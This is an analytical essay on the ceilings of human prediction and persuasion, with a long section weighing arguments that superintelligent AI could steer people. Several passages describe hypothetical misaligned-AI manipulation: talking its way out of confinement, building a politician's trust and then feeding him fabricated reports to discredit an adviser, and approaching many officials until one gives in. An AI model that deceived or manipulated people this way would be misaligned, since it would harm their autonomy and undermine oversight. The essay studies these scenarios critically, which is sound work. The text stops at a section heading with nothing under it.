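# Limits on predicting and influencing human minds and societies

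## What it means for prediction or influence to have a ceiling

A ceiling on prediction or influence is the best performance that any predictor or persuader could reach under stated conditions, which may be higher than the best anyone has reached so far. Prediction here means foreseeing what people and societies will do, and influence means changing what they believe and decide. Sociologists, economists, political scientists and computer scientists have each studied parts of the subject, usually to find out how well an existing method performs. The spread of capable AI has raised the broader question of how well any method could perform, even if used by an intelligence far beyond the human.

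A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacked data or skill, or because the outcome depended on chance that no forecaster could have removed, so a poor forecast does not by itself show where the ceiling lies. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) compares the return of Halley's Comet with the roll of a die. Better measurement and calculation improve a forecast of the comet, but no amount of study helps a gambler predict a fair die correctly more than one time in six. Human behaviour covers most of the range between these two, so the ceiling differs from one prediction task to another. In a study of 50,000 mobile phone users that the paper cites, people spent 70% of their hours at their most-visited location, so a forecaster could be right that often by always naming it. Events such as the 2008 financial crisis are close to the die roll.

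Prediction and influence also need separate treatment. *Limits to prediction* (Salganik and Narayanan, 2024), a reading for a Princeton course, distinguishes predicting in order to adapt from predicting in order to intervene. Officials who forecast a hurricane evacuate the coast without trying to change the storm. When they forecast an epidemic, they hope to prevent it, which takes some power over the outcome as well as a good forecast. Influence is also possible without much prediction. For example, a campaign can raise turnout by two points and never learn which voters it moved. Evidence of a low ceiling on one ability is therefore weak evidence about the other.

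### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling in principle is the performance of a predictor with complete information and unlimited computing power. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined such an intellect in 1814 and concluded that for it "nothing would be uncertain". *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) starts from his passage and distinguishes two kinds of error. Aleatoric error comes from randomness in the world and would remain even with complete information, while epistemic error comes from a lack of knowledge. If physics is deterministic, as Laplace believed, aleatoric error is zero and the ceiling in principle is perfect prediction. Nobody has settled whether physics is deterministic, and no actual forecaster has complete information or unlimited computing power.

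For most purposes, a more useful ceiling is one relative to an information set, which is everything a predictor may know when making the prediction. The timing of the prediction matters as much as the contents of the set. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, contrast forecasts made before a process begins with what they call "peeking", where the forecaster watches the early stages first. A film's opening-weekend revenue helps a great deal in predicting its total revenue, but a studio deciding which film to make cannot use it. How far ahead the predicted event lies also matters. Yan and Rahal point out that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections on.

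Finally, cost, access and time set a practical ceiling. Some facts are knowable but are expensive to collect, are held in records closed by law, or would arrive too late to be useful.

In chaotic systems, a limit on information can be nearly as firm as a limit in principle. Tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the result. If the system is deterministic, a perfect measurement would still permit a perfect forecast. But as Salganik and Narayanan note, any fixed limit on the precision of measurement also limits the accuracy of forecasts, and this limit tightens the further ahead one looks. The forecasting study *As good as it gets* puts the horizon for weather at about two weeks.

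Salganik and Narayanan list six mechanisms that they expect to limit prediction even as data and algorithms improve. Three are properties of the system itself: small differences grow, success leads to more success, and people act strategically on what they foresee. The other three concern the observer: nobody records some of the relevant inputs, there are too few cases to learn from, and the relationships a forecaster has learned drift as society changes. A more capable observer has more room to reduce the observer's difficulties than the system's, although there are still only about eight billion people to study.

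The same division applies to influence. The ceiling in principle is the most that any message could move a given audience. Theorists have derived a formal bound for a fully rational audience. The information set is what the persuader knows about the audience, and the practical ceiling depends on money, time and the audience's willingness to listen.

### What remains when the odds are known

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split prediction error into two parts. They begin with people who are identical on every item in the information set. The best forecast for any of these people is the average outcome of the group, since nothing available tells them apart. Error then arises because individuals differ from their group's average, which the researchers call irreducible error, and because the forecaster has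 estimated that average wrongly, which they call learning error. Averaged over everyone, the two add up:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

A better algorithm reduces learning error but not irreducible error. The forecaster can reduce irreducible error only by changing the task, for example by adding information or predicting a different outcome.

Setting learning error to zero gives the ceiling. Forecasters often score themselves by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. In the terms that Martin and colleagues use, the best attainable score is

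maximum R² = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

where Y is the outcome, X is the information set, Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome across the whole population, and E[Var(Y|X)] is the average variance that remains among people who share the same X.

Suppose that half of the families in a city face a 10% chance of eviction this year and half face a 30% chance. Count an eviction as 1 and no eviction as 0. The overall rate is 20%, so the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 within the safer half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 within the riskier half, for an average of 0.15. A predictor that gives every family's exact chance therefore reaches an R² of 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about 0.06, which leaves 94% of the variation unexplained even though every probability is correct. *As good as it gets* quotes the forecasting scholars Wright and Goodwin, who define an outcome as predictable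 if someone can produce well-calibrated probabilities for it and the true distribution is not too broad. The eviction probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the distribution is too broad for evictions to count as predictable.

The forecast is still useful. Among 10,000 such families, about 2,000 will be evicted, and 1,500 of those will be in the riskier half, so a housing office should send its help there. Other scores give different impressions of the same knowledge. Since no family's risk exceeds one half, the best yes-or-no guess is "no eviction" for everyone, which is right 80% of the time, no better than a guess based only on the citywide rate. Another common score, the AUC, is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen evicted family above a randomly chosen family that stayed, with ties counting half. Coin-flipping gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect knowledge of the odds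 gives 0.66 here. Salganik and Narayanan cite an AUC of about 65% for a state-of-the-art criminal risk algorithm as evidence of poor accuracy. The algorithm is a poor guide to individuals, but we can't tell from its AUC whether it performs badly or is close to its ceiling. Hofman and colleagues showed how much the choice of score matters by applying one simple model to one set of Twitter data. Some defensible choices of metric and sample would have supported a claim of extreme accuracy, and others a claim that 60% of the variance could not be explained.

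The discussion so far took the 10% and 30% chances of eviction as given, but such chances depend on what the forecaster knows. Landlords differ greatly in how readily they evict, as Salganik and Narayanan observe, and a survey of tenants misses the difference. Suppose half of the families in each group have a strict landlord. The 30% group then divides into families with a 50% chance of eviction and families with a 10% chance, and the 10% group into families with a 20% chance and families with a 0% chance. If the predictor can also use this information about landlords, the average remaining variance drops to 0.125 and the ceiling on R² rises from 0.06 to about 0.22, even though nothing about the city has changed.

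For this reason Yan and Rahal object to calling error "irreducible" without naming the information set, and would reserve the word for aleatoric error. Lundberg and colleagues use it for whatever error remains in the stated task. This difference is mainly about terminology, but Yan and Rahal also argue that nobody can know whether all epistemic error has been removed, so nobody can declare that an outcome has reached its final ceiling. This seems right as a point about measurement, because a reliable R² on new cases shows that the ceiling is at least that high but not how much higher it might be. Salganik and Narayanan hoped to find ways to quantify irreducible error in social outcomes and report that they did not succeed. Their list of mechanisms still gives reasons to expect a limit, and where someone can model a mechanism or run it repeatedly, they can estimate that limit.

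Collecting more data has mixed effects, too. More cases reduce only learning error, while more facts about each case reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Lundberg and colleagues studied a survey with 12,942 items per child. If each item had only two possible answers, there would be 2 to the power 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so no forecaster could learn the average outcome for each combination by counting cases. Forecasters need something to make up for the missing cases, such as a theory of which facts matter and how they combine. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that experts on the life course have such a theory, and doubt they ever will. A superior intelligence might do better, and much of the disagreement about predicting individual lives is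 about whether such a theory exists.

### Individuals and totals

The total for a large group can be predictable even when each person's behavior is uncertain. If 10,000 people decide independently whether to do something, and each has a 20% chance of doing it, the expected total is 2,000. Each person contributes a variance of 0.16, and independent variances add, so the total has a variance of 1,600. The square root of that, 40, is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread. About 95% of the time, the total will fall between 1,920 and 2,080, which is within 4% of the expected total.

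Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, tested how well census data could predict how long individual men lived. They linked the 1940 US census to the death records of about 121,000 men born in 1910. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling, a difference that matters to any pension fund. But the best combination of algorithms reached an R² of only 0.013 for individual lifespans, using each man's education, income, race, occupation and other census entries. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, while the men died at ages from 64 to 95. Learning error was small with so many cases, so the low score mostly reflects the information set, which included nothing about health or about events after age 30.

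The calculation for a crowd assumes that people act independently, and social influence removes that independence. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (1996), in *Crime and Social Interactions*, calculated how much this increases the variance of the total. In their model, people stand in a circle. A share π of them decide for themselves and everyone else copies the previous person, so one lawbreaker followed by a thousand imitators produces 1,001 crimes. The variance of the total is then (2 − π)/π times what it would be if everyone acted independently. If half of the 10,000 people decide for themselves, the variance triples and the SD rises from 40 to 69. If only one in a hundred does, the variance is 199 times as large, the SD is about 564, and a total of 1,000 or 3,000 would not be surprising.

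Glaeser and his co-authors found that serious crime rates across 658 American cities in 1985 varied about 1,300 times as much as they would have if people had made independent decisions at a uniform rate. Adjusting for differences between the cities reduced the multiple to about 755. For 1986, with the previous year's crime rate added to the adjustments, it was 155. For suicide, in a smaller sample of 101 cities, it was about 1, as would be expected if people had acted independently. The crime figures are uncertain because they rest on an assumption about how much cities differ in unrecorded ways, and because one offender committing several crimes looks the same in the data as several people copying each other. Even so, the contrast between crime and suicide is large enough to show that aggregates are predictable for some behaviours but not for others in the same country.

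In the same model, however, a forecaster who could identify the people who decide for themselves, and see where they stand, could predict everyone's behaviour. A persuader who changed the mind of one such person would on average change the behaviour of 1/π people, or a hundred if π is one in a hundred. Real networks are much less orderly than a circle, but copying can make a crowd harder to forecast from its averages and easier to influence through the right people.

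### How researchers measure influence

*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) defines persuasive communication as a message from someone with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, and excludes payment and coercion. Because opinions and habits also change for other reasons, researchers measure a message's effect by comparing people who receive it with a control group who do not. They usually report the difference in percentage points (pp) or in standard deviations (SDs), which allow comparison between different scales. For a yes-or-no behaviour that 20% of people do, the SD is 0.4, so an effect of 4 pp equals 0.1 SD.

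*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI moved attitudes 5.9 percentage points further (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5) than 19 professional canvassers from a British firm did. The canvassers' own effect was 6.9 points. This is evidence that AI persuasion is superhuman in the sense of beating skilled human persuaders under the same conditions. It does not imply that AI can persuade anyone of anything, and an average shift cannot show whether many people changed their attitudes slightly or a few changed them a lot.

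An experiment also delivers its message to everyone in the treatment group, which rarely happens outside experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it. In the paper's first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points relative to an unrelated video, and a three-minute film of a teacher had about the same effect. On a five-point index of related opinions, the chatbot's effect was 0.363 points immediately and 0.206 points five weeks later, so retention, the share of an effect that is still measurable later, was about 57%.

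The effect on a population is roughly the effect on each person reached, multiplied by exposure (the share of the population that the message reaches and that attends to it) and by retention (the share of the effect that lasts). If a campaign could get a hypothetical 5% of voters into such a conversation, the effect five weeks later would be 13 × 0.05 × 0.57, or about 0.4 pp. This assumes that voters at large would respond as paid survey-takers did, and that the effect on support for the one policy would fade as the effect on the index did. Doubling the chatbot's effect on each person would raise the result to 0.7 pp, while reaching half the electorate with the original chatbot would raise it to 3.7 pp.

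The same calculation can show that a small effect on a population reflects a large effect on the people reached. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's persuasion rate divides the change in behaviour by the difference in exposure, and then by the share of people who would not have complied anyway. In their hypothetical example, mailers raise turnout by only 1 pp. But if 10% of the intended voters received one, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, meaning that the mailers persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. In a field experiment in New Haven in 1998, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, although canvassers reached only 27% of the households assigned to them. That is about 9 pp per household contacted, and a persuasion rate of about 16%. The share of people who would not have complied anyway also sets a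 ceiling on influence, because where 80% of people already vote, no persuader can raise turnout by more than 20 pp.

The practical ceiling on influence is easiest to see in the cost of exposure. Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the expense of getting people to take part, a chatbot campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional methods. But conventional campaigning was much easier to expand in 2025, because campaigns could buy advertising in bulk and had no comparable way to get millions of voters to talk to a chatbot. The researchers expected that obstacle to shrink as more people used chatbots.

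## The view that a superior intelligence could steer people almost at will

The highest estimates of how much influence is possible come from people who write about advanced AI and its risks. They argue mostly by extrapolation. No existing system has the powers they describe, but they see no reason why human ability should be the limit.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world, including social manipulation, hacking and strategy. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control and win support. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a much higher bar than superhuman persuasion.

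Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the claim about individuals in 2002. He wrote that "Humans are not secure" and that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He also staged role-plays in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a sceptic into releasing it, but the transcripts are unpublished and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). That conclusion does not depend on persuasion. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, for example, argues that even AI of merely human ability could defeat humanity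 by coming to rival it in population and resources.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (the post is reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). His prediction is about the order in which abilities will arrive, and it could be true even if the limit on persuasion is fairly low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds it absurd to think that humans are near that limit. He suggests that an AI that could imitate the best human persuaders, and also had limitless time to think, read every signal closely and practiced against simulated people, would be "a persuasion monster".

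Few people who expect AI to be very persuasive think it could control people completely. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* describes a scale that runs from AI less persuasive than a good salesman to "arbitrary behavioural control", where a noise could make someone pick up an axe. It says it would be surprising if AI went beyond matching history's most charismatic leaders and tailoring its appeal to each of a great many people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes a more alarmed view, but it expects only that AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning on a loyal adviser, and not that AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

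These authors each give part of the argument. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Minds are physical systems, so a sufficiently capable intelligence could model them.
2. Human persuaders differ widely in skill, so the best of them are unlikely to have reached the limit.
3. Most people are susceptible to some persuader, so a system with every persuader's skills would reach most people.
4. A machine can rehearse against simulated people and keep what works.
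5. It can use images, voices, relationships and human intermediaries as well as text.
6. It need not persuade everyone, only enough of the right people.

Most scientists take for granted the philosophical position that minds are physical. How well anyone can model minds is an empirical question, as are the other five premises. For instance, experiments and history can show whether the same people fall for every persuader, or whether a simulated person reacts as the real one does.

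### From a physical mind to a controllable one

If a person can perform an action, there must be some brain state in which they would perform it. As *levels of superpersuasion* points out, a controller would still have to identify that state and then bring it about using only words or sounds. Experimenters have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating specific neurons, but they had to insert proteins that made the neurons sensitive to light and then shine light on the exposed brain. AI models offer a closer parallel, because someone who knows a model's internal weights can construct an innocent-looking input that forces a particular output. Nobody has the equivalent of those weights for a living person, and a conversation reveals very little of them. *levels of superpersuasion* compares the persuader to an attacker facing two computers with identical screens, one running Linux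 and the other Windows, where an attack designed for one will generally fail on the other.

Chaos might also limit a model of the brain, as it limits weather forecasts. Parts of the nervous system can behave chaotically, although researchers have not established whether the brain as a whole does. Suppose that errors in predicting someone's thoughts grew tenfold every minute. Measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only three minutes. This would severely handicap a persuader writing a message in advance, but it would matter less in conversation, where the persuader can adjust to each reply. Such adjustment requires continued contact, however, and once the conversation ends, the target's friends may influence them in the opposite direction.

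Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that greater intelligence generally brings greater power. In a passage that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, he notes that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and people to a man and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a closer comparison. Strong influence is possible in principle because minds are physical, but this does not show that a persuader could get enough information out of a person, or gain enough control over them, through an ordinary conversation.

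### Whether the best human persuaders are near the limit

The blogger Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that persuasive ability stops at the most extreme case observed. Socrates, he says, might have concluded from the weather in Athens that nothing gets much colder than 40°F. Physicists needed experiment and theory to establish that absolute zero is far lower. The analogy is a good reason not to assume that the best persuader observed is the best possible, but it doesn't indicate how much better a persuader could be.

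The argument also assumes that some people are more persuasive than others mostly because they are more skilled. If 1,000 equally skilled agitators each had a one-in-1,000 chance of meeting the right crisis, about one would succeed on average, and historians might well credit him with genius. *levels of superpersuasion* makes this case with examples such as Rasputin, whose hold over the Russian imperial couple owed much to their isolation and their belief that he could heal their son. In reply, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Lenin and Hitler set out their plans in writing years before they took power, and that such open ambition is far more common among dictators than among people in general. This is stronger evidence that ambition matters than that these men were exceptionally skilled, because, as the essay concedes, most people with such ambitions fail. The essay adds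 that an AI could also survive years of failure and could back many human candidates at once, which would make it less dependent on luck.

A reader of the essay raised a different doubt, that evolution may have brought humans closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, because persuading others has probably helped us reproduce for a very long time, while mathematical ability did little to help. But AI has already passed skilled human persuaders in text conversations. According to *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), its advantage came from deploying more information faster, and coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. So the best human persuaders had not reached the limit, although AI's lead so far reflects speed and volume more than a deeper understanding of people.

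### Combining all human persuaders

Even the most successful preachers and salesmen fail with most people. Some people who think AI could be extremely persuasive reply that most of us would still give in to someone, so a system with the abilities of every human persuader would succeed with most of us. Suppose each of 100 persuaders can win over 3% of the population. If being susceptible to one persuader makes a person no more or less susceptible to the others, only about 5% of people (0.97^100) would resist them all, and the combined system could in principle win over the other 95%.

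The result changes if the same people fall for everybody. Suppose 10% of people are credulous, each persuader wins over 30% of them, and nobody else ever gives in. Each persuader still reaches 3% of the population, but all 100 together can't reach more than 10%. Researchers would have to expose the same people to many persuaders to tell the two cases apart. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites people who have lost touch with reality during long exchanges with chatbots as proof that existing AI can manipulate humans. It also accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, which fits the second case better than the first. However, the essay expects smarter models to affect more ordinary people.

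The system must also know which approach to use on whom. If it picks one of the 100 at random and gets a single attempt, its success rate is still 3%. Further attempts help only if earlier failures haven't made the target suspicious, so the argument depends on the system reading people accurately beforehand or on people tolerating many failed attempts.

A more basic problem is that persuasion often depends on who is speaking. *levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of a mother who can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day when the chatbot Claude can't. She will be sad the next time he sees her if he doesn't send them, whereas he can close the laptop on Claude. Other persuaders succeed because of what they can offer, such as money and status from an employer or the start of a romance. Where influence comes from a relationship, a machine that combined the skills of all human persuaders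 could copy their words but would still lack the relationship.

Defenders reply that an AI could build relationships of its own. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggests that increasingly human-like systems may form ongoing relationships with users, which could make them more persuasive. *Powerful misaligned AIs* gives the most detailed version, in which a politician dismisses an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, the politician listens to the AI. It later falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal, and the politician also receives a think-tank report and many emails from constituents, all of which the AI has written or shaped. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the many surprising ones that turned out to be true.

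This is a good answer to the objection about identity, since human advisers gain influence in much the same way. But it describes a different power from the one Yudkowsky claimed for a text-only terminal. The AI needs months of access, and it must be right nearly all the time, which limits how often it can deceive. The scenario also assumes that nobody has taken precautions and that rival AIs don't expose the lie. According to the essay, competition will weaken such checks, because officials who stop to verify everything will fall behind those who trust their AI.

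### Rehearsing on simulated people

Mowshowitz's list of advantages includes a search method from game-playing programs. Such a program tries a move, simulates many possible continuations, and runs more simulations for the moves that turn out well. A persuader could do the same with sentences, given a simulated listener to reply and a way to score the outcome. If the simulation is accurate, persuasion becomes an ordinary optimisation problem, and the machine can make its mistakes in the simulation, where they have no consequences.

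How accurately a particular person can be simulated is crucial, and the harder the machine searches, the more accurate the simulation must be. Suppose it tests 1,000 messages whose real effects follow a bell curve with an SD of 1 percentage point. With a perfect simulator, the message it picks will on average be about 3.2 points better than a typical one. If the simulator's estimates contain random errors with an SD of 3 points, the winning message will look about 10 points better than typical, but its real advantage will average only about 1 point, because the search mostly selects overestimates. If the simulator is usually accurate but occasionally wildly wrong, a longer search tends to find the wild errors, and the gain may disappear. A commenter on *my brush with superhuman persuasion* makes the same point about language models that play the part of users, which a persuader can learn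 to exploit in ways that do not carry over to humans.

An AI could also practise persuasion on real people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* describes how companies could optimise chatbots for engagement across millions of daily users, then retrain them to persuade. *Risks from AI persuasion* calls persuasion "easy-to-train-for". Sceptics answer that developers have no cheap way to measure whether a reply changed someone's mind, so a system gets little useful feedback. Such training is at least feasible, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested models that had been trained to persuade. Choosing what to reward is harder. Agreement at the end of a chat is easy to record, but a persuader who wants someone to betray a colleague next month won't find out whether it worked until then, and gets only one result to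 learn from.

### Other channels and the right people

A system that can use voice, video and human helpers has more ways to influence people than one confined to text. For example, it may be able to recruit a target's old friend, who has a relationship with the target that a machine cannot have. The friend still has to be willing, and the friendship may not survive if the target learns who is behind the request.

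*my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, about whether users could persuade the market's creator, who writes Manifold's newsletter, to resolve it "yes". He promised to try hard to resolve it "no", and privately gave the users about a 20% chance. They succeeded, helped by about $4,000 in donations to charity, a month of messages and a personal appeal from a user who had a side bet with his son. An AI with a budget could plainly do something similar. But if bribery and blackmail count as persuasion, the limit on persuasion depends partly on how much the persuader can pay or threaten, and a high limit is weaker evidence that argument is powerful.

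The last premise is much less demanding than the others, because a persuader who can choose among targets does not need to persuade each one reliably. If any one of 50 officials could grant what an AI wants, and each independently had a 5% chance of giving in, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would give in. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that the heads of AI companies will be among the first targets, and argues that they are unusually easy to win over because they already tend to expect AI to turn out well.

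An institution's structure can reverse this arithmetic. If five officials must all agree, and each has a 50% chance of giving in, the AI succeeds only 3% of the time. Failed attempts also put the AI at risk when targets can report them. Suppose it approaches officials one at a time, each with a 5% chance of giving in, and one in ten of those who refuse raises the alarm. Its chance of succeeding before someone reports it is about one in three, however many officials remain. The AI may still succeed, particularly where one person can act alone, but persuading the most susceptible of 50 officials does not show that it could steer the other 49.

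## The view that ceilings are low, and the view that a small edge is enough

Many people who study prediction and persuasion doubt that any intelligence could steer people almost at will. Some think that chance and human resistance keep the ceilings low, and that people are already near a few of them. Others are less concerned with the ceilings and argue that even a modest advantage in persuasion could change who holds power if it were cheap and available everywhere.

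### Low ceilings on prediction

The sociologist Duncan Watts, who co-wrote *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, has long argued that social outcomes are less predictable than they look. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2011) he attributes much of their apparent predictability to hindsight. For example, critics explain the fame of the Mona Lisa by describing the painting, although it became famous worldwide only after a thief took it from the Louvre in 1911. Once people know what succeeded, they can always find reasons for it, and those reasons make the success seem foreseeable.

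In 2010 Watts and three colleagues, including Daniel Reeves, compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with very simple statistical models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for film revenues. The sports model used only which team was at home and how often each had won. If a crowd of bettors can barely improve on that, there may be little other information that would make the predictions better.

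The blogger Scott Alexander objects that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Watts and his colleagues had anticipated this and looked separately at lopsided games, where the best market's error was 13.0 on their scale and the simple model's was 13.5. A second objection is that the film model already had a good deal of information, including the number of screens and the volume of Google searches. A more basic problem is that two forecasters may lack the same information, so the gap between them doesn't show how far either is from the ceiling.

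Alexander thinks AI will probably far outperform the best human forecasters, but his estimates of the ceiling are modest. If a market full of top forecasters gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, he guesses that the best possible AI would on average give it 54% to 62%. The higher figure assumes that forecasters are as far from perfection as chess champions are. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting, which is closer to Alexander's view than the two sides' slogans suggest.

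In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the low-ceiling view to AI. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can leave people far behind, as it did in chess. In many others, they expect a high "irreducible error" and think humans already perform close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

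They clarified the forecasting claim in September 2025, in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that the irreducible error isn't fixed, since better polling makes better forecasts possible. But huge amounts of calculation don't help in forecasting as they do in chess, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data. In other words, they think the best forecasters have little learning error left, whatever information is available.

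Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish predicting technology from predicting its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted what AI would be like in 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that he got even the direction of the social effects mostly wrong, as he has conceded. This is only one person's record, though he is an unusually good forecaster.

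*ai is not normal technology* (2026), a critical essay, replies that a plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling. Protein structure predictions were stuck at about 40% accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The warning is fair, but a protein's structure depends on physical facts that scientists already knew, while an election depends partly on events that have not yet happened.

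The essay also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor count AI tools as part of human ability, so any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in humans. Even by that definition, their prediction could fail. In chess, according to the essay, teams of a human and a computer beat computers alone until about 2013, when the human stopped adding anything. If the same happens in forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong. AI has come close to the accuracy of the best human forecasters, and in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander expects to know within two years whether it will level off at about the human standard. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan still defended the general framework, but made an exception for a discontinuity such as self-improving AI.

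### Low ceilings on persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. He says propagandists, preachers and advertisers succeed mainly when they tell people what they already believe or want to hear. He accepts that false beliefs are common, but points out that few people make sacrifices to act on them. Many Americans told pollsters they believed a rumour about child abuse at a Washington pizzeria. One of them went there with a rifle, but nearly all the others did nothing. Mercier attributes people's resistance to being fooled to evolved habits of judging what they hear, known as epistemic vigilance, which he says developed because listeners would have stopped listening if speakers had regularly harmed them.

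If he is right, what a persuader asks for matters a great deal. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after talking to a chatbot loses nothing by being wrong, while someone who hands over their savings loses a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only the second kind of case, so it is compatible with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which found that AI was at least as persuasive as expert debaters on political topics.

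*AI is not normal technology* nevertheless describes the persuasion prediction as "already being falsified". It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, out-argued humans in most debates. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Nobody in the debates was asked to act against their own interests. The suicides are much more relevant, but individual cases cannot show what a human manipulator would have achieved with the same people. The prediction is also hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor leave "self-interest" undefined. For instance, a person who gives to charity after a conversation has less money, but may have got what they wanted.

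Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that extraordinary political talent exists. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, and he knows of no good example of someone who did it repeatedly in different political environments. He thinks the simplest explanation is that they were the right people at the right time. Similarly, hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work, and past a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. He expects high skill ceilings in fields with clear rules and little noise, like chess, and low ones in politics.

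Repeated success is a demanding test, though. Suppose an ordinary ambitious politician has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning national power and a gifted one has a 1 in 100 chance. Even the gifted one would succeed in two unrelated environments only once in 10,000 tries, and hardly anyone gets to try twice. So history would contain very few repeat winners even if talent made a hundredfold difference. The point about sales is stronger, but it should worry people who fear AI as much as it reassures them, because a machine can make a huge number of attempts.

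### Whether natural selection has used up the headroom

The evolutionary argument for a low ceiling on persuasion is that natural selection tends to find the easy improvements first. If persuading others helped our ancestors reproduce and proving theorems did not, humans should already have most of the easy improvements in persuasion but very few of those in mathematics. AI should therefore overtake people sooner, and by a wider margin, in mathematics than in persuasion.

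The evidence so far loosely fits this. An AI has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, whereas coached human experts could still tie with an AI persuader limited to human speed and message length. But the difference could also arise because a computer can check a proof, which lets an AI practise mathematics almost without limit, while finding out whether someone has really changed their mind is slow and expensive.

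Natural selection is also limited to modifying existing bodies. It made cheetahs very fast, but cars are faster. A human persuader can hold only one serious conversation at a time, forgets much of it, and has one lifetime to practise. An AI has none of these limits, so the best design for a human brain may be far from the best possible persuader. Alexander made a similar argument about forecasting, on the grounds that humans never evolved to score well in forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their case doesn't depend on biology, because human ability comes largely from tools and training.

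Selection favoured resistance to persuasion as well as skill at it, because people who were easy to talk out of their food or their allies would have left fewer descendants. But that resistance evolved when every persuader was human. We judge people partly by their reputation and by how much effort they make. A thoughtful 600-word reply from a stranger is some evidence of goodwill because it took them time, but a chatbot can write one for everyone. Defences that evolved against humans might therefore fail against machines, just as many island birds that evolved without rats had no defence when rats arrived.

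But some defences work no matter who is speaking. People can compare a claim with what they already know, and they can learn to distrust machines in general. So the history of selection gives us little reason to think that the ceiling is either close or very high.

### A small edge used widely

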